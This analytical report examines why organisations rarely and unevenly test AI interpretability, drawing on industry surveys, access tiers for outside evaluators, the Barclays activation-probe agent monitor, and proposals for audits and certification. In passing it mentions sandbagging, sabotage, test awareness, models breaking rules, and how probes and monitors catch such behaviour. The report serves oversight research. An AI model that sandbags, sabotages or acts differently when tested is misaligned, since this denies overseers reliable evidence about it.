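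Independent researchers have done a good deal of white-box work, including the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game and FAR.AI's deception probes, using models they had trained themselves or whose weights anyone can download. Such studies can test the tools, but they can't confirm a particular reading of Mythos 5. To confirm one, an outside evaluator would need to run the tools on Anthropic's model, choose the transcripts independently, and include innocent comparisons, such as a web address split to fit on a line. "De facto white-box" access would allow this without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights.

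## What organisations report about their testing

Anthropic publishes long accounts of its internal tests, but most organisations that use AI publish little about how they test it. Information about their testing comes mainly from surveys and interviews, and almost all of it concerns explainability. None of the surveys below reports how many organisations examine a model's activations.

The surveys show that companies measure explainability much less often than accuracy, and that more companies regard explainability as a risk than act on it. None of the surveys ranks interpretability testing as the least consistent kind of AI testing. To support that claim, a survey would need to include a question about how regularly organisations do this testing.

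### What companies measure in production

The most specific figures on testing come from HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE*, a June 2026 survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies. HFS asked what their organisations currently measure to judge the quality of AI systems already in use. The last column of the table gives the chance that two organisations picked at random would answer differently, calculated from those answers as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of organisations that measure the item.

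| What the organisation measures | Share | Chance that two organisations differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 21% |
| Privacy compliance | 55% | 50% |
| Reliability across varied inputs | 52% | 50% |
| Bias and fairness | 47% | 50% |
| Safety and resistance to attack | 46% | 50% |
| F1 score (another measure of correct predictions) | 41% | 48% |
| Explainability | 37% | 47% |
| Evidence of regulatory compliance | 35% | 46% |

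Explainability ranks seventh of eight, but its exact rank means little because only about two people in the sample of 101 separate it from regulatory evidence. Even if HFS had sampled at random, the true share for explainability could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 46%. Only accuracy has a share clearly different from the others.

"Least consistent" could mean that organisations differ from each other more on this practice than on any other. The last column measures that difference. Explainability doesn't rank first, and every item except accuracy scores about the same. The phrase could also mean that an organisation tests some of its models and skips others. The answers to HFS's question don't show this, because a company that measures explainability on one system out of twenty gives the same answer as one that measures it on all twenty.

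The question also concerns systems already in use. A bank that checks its lending model's explanations before launch and never again should answer no, while one that launches without any check but later starts reviewing customer complaints about unclear explanations might answer yes. The share that tests explanations before release could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

The 37% figure doesn't show which companies can explain their AI systems' decisions. HFS Research concludes that the other 63% have no structured answer when a regulator or customer asks why an AI system made a decision, but a lender with a simple scorecard can give accurate reasons without measuring explainability as a separate quality. A company in the 37% may also measure something that wouldn't help a refused applicant, since HFS's published results don't include what these companies measured.

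A second question, about testing methods, only partly shows how the 37% do it. The most common method was manual review of a sample of outputs (73%), followed by software-testing tools adapted for AI (61%) and general monitoring of computer systems (59%). About a quarter used a dedicated AI validation platform, and 14% had an outside audit. The nine methods listed did not include feature attribution, tests of explanations with users, or inspection of activations. Some companies may do these things under another heading, but the survey doesn't show how many.

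HFS ran the survey in partnership with QualiZeal, a company that sells testing services. The report advises companies to fund their testing teams properly, and to "close the gap or outsource it" if they don't. QualiZeal's commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the survey answers than on HFS's language about legal minefields and documented negligence, though it is no reason to think the figures are false.

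### Seeing the risk and acting on it

The consulting firm McKinsey asks about explainability as a risk in two surveys, which are easy to confuse partly because both produced a figure of 40% for 2024.

*Building AI trust* reports that in McKinsey's 2024 annual survey on the state of AI, 40% of respondents identified explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, and 17% said they were working to mitigate it. *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) covers the next round, which had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries. It reports that explainability was the second most common source of negative consequences from AI, after inaccuracy, yet was "not among the most commonly mitigated" risks.

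McKinsey did find that the share of respondents reporting work on explainability had grown since 2022, the last time it asked about AI risks in general. But respondents also reported doing more about other risks. The average number of AI risks they said they were managing rose from two to four over the same three years.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which covers the newest survey round, with 1,719 respondents, again lists explainability among the risks that organisations are working to mitigate. "High performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with a significant effect on profits, report working on more risks than others do. This might mean that careful companies get more from AI. It might also mean that companies with many AI systems run into more problems, as McKinsey suggested when it found the same pattern a year earlier.

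The other survey covers responsible AI, a broad term for practices meant to keep AI systems safe, fair and reliable. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes its latest round, which reached about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. The annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the results for each risk. The table shows the nine risks, out of 15, that respondents most often considered relevant.

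| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Unintended actions by the system | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Damage to reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
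| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |

Explainability ranks eighth of 15 risks in both columns. At least 13% of respondents consider it a relevant risk but do nothing about it, the second-largest gap of the 15. McKinsey names intellectual property and personal privacy as the risks where action lags most, but in these figures the gap is larger for explainability than for either.

Both figures for explainability were slightly higher in the previous round, at 40% and 26%. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes that round, which surveyed more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. With samples of this size, falls of three or four points could easily be chance. The share mitigating inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which is much too large a change to be chance. Companies seem to have put their additional effort into reducing inaccuracy rather than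 improving explainability.

An organisation can mitigate a risk without testing for it. A bank could sensibly reduce its explainability risk by choosing a simpler model, limiting what a language model may decide, or having an officer write every refusal letter. So neither the 23% nor the 17% from 2024 is an estimate of how many organisations test explanations.

The surveys may also understate the problem, because a company that has never checked its model's explanations is less likely to discover that they are wrong, and so has less reason to call explainability a relevant risk.

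### Ownership and resources

Testing also needs a clear owner. In the HFS Research survey, 29% of organisations spread responsibility for AI quality over several teams with no single owner, and another 8% said nobody was clearly accountable. The team that builds the models was responsible at 22% of organisations, the software-quality team at 15%, and the risk or compliance function at 12%.

HFS calls it a conflict of interest when builders test their own model. That objection is fair for final approval, but builders are often the only people with the access and skill to do the technical work, especially internal inspection. A company could let them run the tests while someone else sets the pass mark and reads the results.

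Stanford HAI gives a lower figure for missing ownership. In the latest McKinsey trust survey, 5% of organisations had no business function with primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9%. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the HFS survey covered quality, the McKinsey survey covered governance, and only HFS listed shared responsibility as a separate answer. A company might have a governance officer who approves policies but nobody who decides whether a model's explanations are good enough.

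Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI report better practice. McKinsey reports that organisations where a specialist AI governance role or internal audit and ethics teams were accountable averaged 2.6 on its four-level scale of responsible-AI maturity, while those with no accountable function averaged 1.8. This doesn't prove that appointing an owner improves testing, because companies that already take the subject seriously are more likely to appoint one.

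Among HFS's respondents, 65% said their software-quality teams had taken on AI validation and testing in the past 18 to 24 months, but only 24% said budget and staff had fully kept pace with the team's wider duties. Another 48% had received some extra resources but not enough, 23% had taken on the work without any, and 6% had seen their resources shrink. Leaders of testing teams have an interest in saying they need more money, so these answers are better evidence of how stretched the teams feel than of what the testing costs.

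HFS listed seven new duties, including fairness, security and regulatory compliance but not explainability. Explainability may come under "AI model validation", where it would compete for time with everything else in that category. Although 57% of organisations were running generative AI in production, only 31% had a formal AI validation framework in operation and 30% had a dedicated AI quality team.

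### The obstacles that respondents name

The available survey answers about obstacles concern responsible AI or AI governance as a whole, which includes privacy, security and staff training as well as interpretability. No survey cited here asked specifically what stops organisations from testing interpretability.

Stanford HAI reports the following obstacles from the two rounds of the trust survey. It labels the rounds 2024 and 2025, although McKinsey finished the later one in January 2026.

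| Main obstacle to responsible AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) found a different top barrier. Asked what holds back AI governance, 45% of respondents said their organisation puts speed to market first. The figure was 56% among technical leaders, a group ranging from engineering managers to C-level executives. The next most common answers were lack of budget (34%) and internal knowledge (33%).

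These results seem to conflict partly because the trust survey's published list of obstacles does not include speed to market. Respondents under time pressure would have had to choose another option, perhaps a shortage of resources. Which obstacle ranks first therefore depends partly on the options offered. The findings on knowledge and budget are safer because both obstacles rank near the top in both surveys.

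A third of the technical leaders in Gradient Flow's survey named a lack of executive sponsorship or priority, while 14% of respondents to the trust survey named a lack of executive support. This difference may also reflect who was asked, since people responsible for AI governance or investment may be less likely to identify themselves as the obstacle.

In Gradient Flow's results, the obstacles also varied with company size. Small and medium-sized companies complained more about budget (40% and 39%), while 42% of large companies said they lacked internal knowledge. For example, a small lender may never buy an explanation tool, while a large bank can pay for one but may have few people who can tell whether its output is right.

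Gradient Flow surveyed 351 people and based most of its analysis on the 316 whose organisations were interested in generative AI. It recruited respondents through its own newsletter, that of the survey's sponsor Pacific AI, industry partners and online advertisements, so people already interested in governance are probably overrepresented. The report also contains at least one error, giving the share of small companies that monitor their AI systems in production as 9% in one place and 29% in another. The 45% for speed to market appears consistently, but it is best read as evidence of a common complaint rather than a measurement of how many companies skip tests to save time.

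### How practitioners see explainability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 practitioners from 15 companies in five countries for 45 to 70 minutes each. Several worked on financial fraud or risk, and others on recommendations, advertising or software bugs. The researchers asked participants to rate nine qualities of a model from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important), explain their ratings, and describe the problems they had in achieving each quality.

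Explainability was one of the nine properties, along with correctness, robustness, efficiency, fairness, privacy, scalability, deployability and maintainability. All 15 participants agreed that the list covered their main concerns. Practitioners therefore recognise explainability as part of a model's quality, so the low figures in the surveys are unlikely to be due to ignorance of the idea.

Recognising a quality does not mean prioritising it, and priorities depended on the application. For example, people who worked on real-time systems ranked efficiency above correctness. If even correctness can rank below efficiency, explainability may not get priority either. The paper's abstract highlights results on correctness, efficiency, deployability, scalability and unbalanced data, but none on explainability.

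Wang and colleagues then turned their interview findings into statements and asked 50 other practitioners whether they agreed. Seven of the eight findings had good support and one had partial support. The survey makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to the 15 people interviewed, but they still aren't estimates for the whole industry. The researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, and the survey respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

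Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* found that AI builders concentrate on accuracy and on finding faults in the system, rather than on helping users and affected people understand decisions. Leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because they felt little pressure to comply with legislation. Mozilla also found plenty of research on explanation tools but fewer examples of organisations using them effectively.

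This suggests one way the survey figures could mislead. If an engineer uses feature attribution to find out why a fraud model fails on certain transactions, the company can truthfully report that it uses an explainability method. But a customer whose payment the model blocked may still get no usable reason. The Bank of England's 2024 figures for feature importance and SHAP have the same limit, because they don't show whether the output reached a customer or even a loan officer.

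### What a "yes" can mean

Small differences in wording can greatly change a survey's results. About 8% of organisations in the trust survey reported an AI incident. In the state of AI survey, which McKinsey ran about half a year earlier, 51% of respondents at organisations using AI had seen at least one negative consequence. Stanford HAI defines an incident as actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property, whereas a wrong answer can count as a "negative consequence". "Explainability" is at least as open to interpretation, so a gap of ten or twenty points between two surveys may come only from how the question was worded.

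A yes also doesn't show how good an organisation's practices are. Gradient Flow makes this point about several of its own yes-or-no questions, including those on annual training and plans for responding to AI incidents. Of its respondents, 54% said their organisation had such a plan, but Gradient Flow cites anecdotal evidence that very few organisations have a thorough one. Similarly, a bank that files a SHAP chart with each decision could truthfully claim to measure explainability, and so could one that checks its explanations against edited applications and tests them with loan officers. Tests with people are rare even in research on explainable AI, so most companies probably don't run them.

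Internal inspection barely appears in this evidence. Stanford HAI's definition of explainability covers only reasons for a system's outputs. Wang and colleagues started from a list that used the word "interpretability" and renamed it "explainability" to match industry usage. They also allowed for remarks that did not fit any of their nine qualities, but these were rare and formed no pattern. So there is no sign that practitioners at ordinary companies think of internal inspection as a separate task, although some might mention it under robustness if an interviewer asked.

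A low rate of internal inspection among such companies would not be surprising or necessarily a failing. In Gradient Flow's survey, 31% of respondents said their organisation deploys AI but does not develop it. Companies that rent a model can't inspect it, so it is more useful to know whether they asked the developer about its internal tests. None of the surveys reports this.

Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine responsible-AI benchmarks, and most entries in its table are empty. None of the nine benchmarks tests explanations or internal states. Stanford HAI notes that developers do run their own safety evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. It also says there is no standardised data for tracking explainability over time.

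A better survey would ask each organisation about its last ten releases. It would ask for how many of them someone tested the model's explanations or inspected its internals before launch, what result would have counted as a failure, and whether any release changed because of a failure. An organisation that tested four of the ten would be testing inconsistently, and researchers could compare that count with the counts for accuracy or fairness testing.

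## Why organisations test for it rarely and unevenly

The surveys didn't ask organisations why they skip interpretability testing, so the reasons have to be inferred from what the tests require, how much they find, and who runs them anyway. Most of the likely reasons apply mainly to internal inspection. Companies can test explanations with only inputs, outputs and a few people to read them, so those that don't usually have more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or money.

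### No agreed pass mark

A manager deciding whether to pay for a test will ask what a bad result would change. A bank sends back a lending model if its accuracy falls below the minimum in the contract, but nobody has agreed what should happen if a deception probe flags 3% of a model's replies. The probe test therefore looks like an expense that can't affect the release decision. Running it may even seem risky, because the company might later have to explain a worrying score it didn't know how to interpret.

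Researchers have little incentive to fill this gap. Orgad and colleagues point out that an interpretability paper can be accepted for a new method without evidence that the method helps anyone make a decision. Even at a 2025 workshop on making the field more practical, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough.

But companies run many tests that have no agreed pass mark. Nearly half of the companies in the HFS Research survey measure fairness, which researchers define in several incompatible ways. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors have no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI systems. Anthropic inspected Mythos Preview at length without stating what result would have counted as a failure.

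An organisation can also set its own pass mark, as long as it does so before seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, for audits. A bank with 200 refused test applications could decide in advance that correcting the problem named in each refusal letter must raise the approval score for at least 190 of them. The bank couldn't lower the pass mark after a bad result, though it could still choose an easy one at the start.

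### No access to the weights

A company that rents a model through an interface can't inspect its activations, so it has to rely on the developer. The data scientist Christian Debes told Help Net Security that he constantly sees executives accept vendors' assurances because they lack the expertise to check them. Lack of access explains why deployers rarely do internal inspection, but not why so few measure explainability, since editing an application and running it through the model again requires only black-box access.

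*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside testers can do at each level of access. The last column adds examples of tests each level makes possible.

| Access | What the tester can do | Tests this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the written reasoning, with safety filters off, or on a version without safety training | Edited-prompt tests, attempts to make the model misbehave |
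| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible next tokens and some activations, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| White-box | Also change activations, use gradients, and fine-tune the model towards any objective | Steering, patching, circuit tracing |

The boundary between the last two levels isn't settled. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) counts steering as a grey-box method because a tester can do it with access to a single layer. A contract that promises "grey-box access" might therefore not let an outside tester check whether a concept affects the model's behaviour.

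Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would help outside testers miss fewer dangers. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply to a prompt once in 10,000 runs. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the tester knew which reply to look for and could see the token probabilities, they could calculate its likelihood without sampling. Deeper access would also let outsiders check a developer's claims, such as Anthropic's readings of what Mythos 5 represented when it broke a rule.

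Activations depend on the prompt just as outputs do. FAR.AI's probe, for example, caught a model's false denials in one setting but almost never in another. Tlaie and Farrell, who compare black-box testing to "asking a machine whether it is safe", are therefore too optimistic when they argue that looking inside a model can reveal harmful capabilities independently of how someone deploys it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box tests as a minimum, partly because anyone with access can query an AI system repeatedly.

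The objections to deeper access concern security, trade secrets and staff time. Charnock and colleagues set them out on developers' behalf:

- Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct part of its weights.
- A tester who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another.
- A dishonest tester could use a version without safety training to plan a cyber-attack.
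- The developer's own staff have to set up and supervise the access.

These are good reasons not to hand over the weights, but much weaker reasons to refuse a tester who wants to run an agreed probe on the developer's servers and take away one score per transcript. Charnock and colleagues suggest this kind of controlled interface, along with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, which other industries already use. However, secure enclaves, which let people compute on data they can't see, need every party online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell consider visits to the developer's offices the best option, though not yet feasible.

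Lack of access can't explain why developers don't consistently test their own models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the weights of their models, but neither committed in its 2025 framework to inspecting them before release. Deployers can sometimes get access too, by choosing a model with downloadable weights.

### What Barclays built

Two analysts at Barclays did exactly that. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks in steps and can use tools such as a market-data service. The monitor works on two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Before each step it does the following:

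1. It records the activations at several layers and averages them over the last 32 tokens.
2. It converts the averages into features, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already published.
3. One probe estimates whether the step requires a tool, and another rates the next tool action as low, medium or high risk.

The bank could then let the action proceed, send it to a person for review, or block it. Here the probes monitor the model's internals while it is in use instead of testing them before release. The same probes could also run on recorded tasks before a launch.

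On new examples from the same dataset, the first probe was correct on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, where always giving the more common answer would have scored just over 50%. The risk probe scored 90.3% and 88.5%, but most actions were low-risk, so these scores are less than two percentage points above the 88.8% and 86.7% that a monitor would have got by calling every action low-risk. The results on high-risk actions are more informative. GPT-OSS's probe caught 49 of 69 and rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. A bank could use the risk probe as an extra warning, but not as the only check on an agent that can send payments.

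Simpler probes that read the activations directly were more accurate on these examples, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because a reviewer can see which ones set off a warning. That helps much more when the label is "usernames, passwords, authentication", as it was for one of Gemma's main risk features, than when it is "motivation / overcoming challenges", which was among the top five for GPT-OSS.

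The trade press was more excited, with Mannix (2026) describing a "research setup" that "reads the mind" of agents in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. "Research setup" is the safer phrase, since neither the article's description nor the paper shows that Barclays uses the monitor in its business. In an earlier paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) called such methods "not yet widely adopted" and noted that their views were not necessarily the bank's. Financial researchers had already tried the methods by then. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, processed a request to identify possible violations of fair-lending law.

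The Barclays work shows that an organisation's access to a model's internals depends partly on which model it chooses. A bank that wants to inspect its model can choose one with public weights, though it may be less capable. The bank can't assume that results from inspecting GPT-OSS hold for a different model that it rents.

### Cost and scarce skills

Inspecting a model's internals can produce a lot of data. Suppose a developer saves a model's activations to train a sparse autoencoder, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers stored in two bytes each. At one layer, each token takes 16,384 bytes, so a billion tokens take about 16 terabytes, compared with around 4 gigabytes for the text. One layer would fit on a large hard drive, but all 80 layers of a big model would take about 1.3 petabytes. The developer can avoid storing activations by computing them as needed and discarding them, but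 it must then run the model again for each new experiment.

Developers may have to redo interpretability work for each new version of a model, because further training changes the weights and therefore the activations. Tatsat and Shater warn that the meaning of a feature can drift between versions. A developer that updates its model every two months could have to retrain its interpretability tools, relabel features and set new thresholds six times a year. But tools can sometimes be reused. Anthropic trained its autoencoder for Mythos Preview on one saved version and used it to search transcripts from several points in training.

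Probes need far less storage. Activations from the 32 prompts that Heidari and colleagues used to find a test-awareness direction would take about half a megabyte per layer at this size. Storage therefore can't explain why an organisation with access to the weights never tries even a simple probe.

Few figures are published on the resources these tests need, and most are in hours rather than money. They range from the 10 hours on one chip needed to train an activation oracle for a small model up to the 160 person-hours the British team spent looking for sandbagging models. The main expense of explainability tests is probably staff time, since a bank, for example, has to take loan officers away from their normal work to find out whether an explanation helps them.

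Skills may be harder to get than equipment. Orgad and colleagues write that internal methods require a deep understanding of how models work and experience with specialised software, so outsiders rarely adopt them when something simpler is available. Experts are also scarce among auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that many people who know frontier AI well own shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest barring lead auditors from holding shares in the audited company and requiring other team members to disclose theirs.

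Open tools reduce these costs considerably. Tatsat and Shater didn't have to train their own autoencoders, which is the expensive part, so the two of them could apply the method to two models. But the published tools are for models with public weights, so they are little help to a company that pays for access to a closed model.

Automated auditing saves more work in searching for problems than in judging the results. An agent can hold thousands of conversations and summarise them overnight. But in Anthropic's test with three saboteurs, the agent's report missed two, and AuditBench's agent often ignored useful tools. A company without specialists would have trouble noticing either mistake.

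### Little added information

An organisation with access, money and staff can still reasonably decide that internal inspection isn't worth the effort. In AuditBench, the internal tools barely improved on plain conversation with the model, while the best behavioural tools helped a lot. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

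The methods can also give inconsistent results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide to the field, reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and produced different maps. According to the guide, attempts to use such maps, for example in lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods.

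FAR.AI's probes, which caught sabotage better than text monitors did, are an important exception, as are tools that pick up signs of unstated test awareness. The value that internal tools add therefore seems to depend on the task. They have done best when testers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, and worst when testers had to discover an unknown flaw, as audits before release often require.

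This is probably the best reason for most deployers to leave internal inspection to the developer, but it is a weak justification for skipping explainability tests. A bank can know that its model is 95% accurate without knowing whether the reasons in its refusal letters are true, because accuracy tests don't check those reasons.

Developers could make the value of interpretability tools easier to judge by counting the additional problems they help find. Two teams could examine the same model for the same number of hours, one with access to activations and one without, and publish how many confirmed problems each found. If Anthropic reported how many training faults only its search of model internals had caught, other companies would have a much better basis for deciding whether to build a similar tool.

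### Short release schedules

Interpretability tests share the limited time before a launch with every other check. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, they write, evaluators usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. Short deadlines particularly discourage internal inspection, because testers may first have to train a probe for an unfamiliar model and check that it works.

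Ordinary companies face this pressure as well. Debes says that when a model gives a confident wrong answer, most teams log it, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. Finding the cause can take a long time, and many organisations budget for new features instead.

Interpretability tests can fit into a short schedule. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview included one, which was possible because the company had already built the tools. But the check missed the model's most worrying behaviour, possibly because it was done so quickly.

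Giving evaluators more time would help, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the model can change substantially during a 20-day evaluation, so evaluators may not test the version that is released. It would be better to give them earlier versions during training, so that they could prepare their tools and spend the last week on the final model. They would still have to check that probes built on an early version work on the final model.

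### No rule that compels internal inspection

A team that has to cut tests will usually keep the ones the law requires, and no law or standard discussed here clearly requires anyone to inspect a model's activations. Banks, by contrast, have to give refused applicants accurate reasons, and explanation methods are common there. Tatsat and Shater's 2025 paper lists SHAP, LIME, decision trees and tests with altered inputs among the techniques for credit scoring, and most firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey reported using feature importance or SHAP.

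The law may not be the main reason, however. A traditional credit model has a few dozen inputs, the bank usually has full access to it, and banks have employed people to validate such models for years, so access, cost and skills are all smaller problems. A fairer comparison would be between a scorecard and a language model that the same bank uses to decide on loans, because American lenders must give accurate reasons in either case. If the bank tests the scorecard's explanations but not the language model's, the legal duty alone isn't enough to make it test. Some firms expressed doubts to the Bank of England about explaining complex models, which suggests that many banks would show this pattern.

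Companies also do internal inspections when no law requires them, as Anthropic and the Barclays analysts did. A rule would probably lead more companies to inspect their models, but the quality of the inspections would depend heavily on what the rule required.

### Whether certification would help

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers use evidence from inside models. Developers would design models to record which internal components produced each decision. A certifier could then repeat a standard set of interventions on every new version, and an insurer could base its prices partly on how robust the safety-related components were.

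Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits, in which independent auditors would examine a whole company, with access to model internals where needed. The auditors would rate how much confidence their findings deserve on a four-level scale. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

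The main objection is that a requirement introduced too early rewards paperwork. Debes expects the AI Act to begin as "compliance theater" at many organisations, with thorough-looking documents that help nobody understand the system. Sengupta and colleagues warn that their own proposal could lead to "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny. They also cite research suggesting that several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour, in which case two certifiers could approve contradictory explanations of one model.

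Tlaie and Farrell reply that missing infrastructure is a reason to start sooner, because an industry's poor habits become harder to change once they are established. They suggest beginning with frontier models and high-stakes uses. They also point to EU law, which already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and relevant data.

Their reply works for some requirements but not for others. Requiring developers to give outside testers secure access, or to publish which internal tests they ran and what they found, would be useful even if today's tools turned out to be poor. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods. But published audits miss too many concealed flaws to support a certificate stating that a model's internals are free of hidden problems, and buyers might trust such a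 certificate more than the evidence deserves.

Certificates would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse when a model changes in an important way, but acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should count. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work also has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want research on ways to pay auditors that avoid this dependence.

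Regulators could make paperwork less useful by requiring a demonstration. Before a developer could cite an internal test as evidence of safety, its team would have to succeed in an auditing game, in which an outside auditor plants flaws in some copies of the model and leaves others sound. Success would be necessary but not sufficient, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A bank could give a simpler demonstration of the same kind, using edited applications that the auditor picks at random.

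### Why organisations that do test differ

Even when nearly all organisations test their AI tools, they can do it in very different ways. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated platform or environment for testing. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool worked in the hospital's routine, others to mean tracking its accuracy, bias and safety over time. The interviews concerned AI testing in general, but organisations probably differ at least as much over what "interpretability testing" means, because the term covers two activities with almost nothing in common.

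Internal inspection is probably rare mainly because no rule covers it and current tools are weak at finding unknown flaws. Both conditions are much the same for every developer, so they can't by themselves explain the differences between developers.

Access to models, staff skills and deadlines vary even within one company. A bank may own its credit scorecard and have staff to validate it, but rent its language model, have no one to validate it, and face a launch date that leaves no time for tests with loan officers. The bank could then test the scorecard's explanations every year and never test the language model's. An outsider would call that inconsistent, although each decision might make sense to the team that made it.

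The lack of a shared pass mark has a different effect, because it lets organisations' testing practices diverge without encouraging any particular one. A bank that only files SHAP charts has no reason to think it tests less thoroughly than one that reruns edited applications through its model. A law that only required both banks to test for interpretability would not remove that difference.
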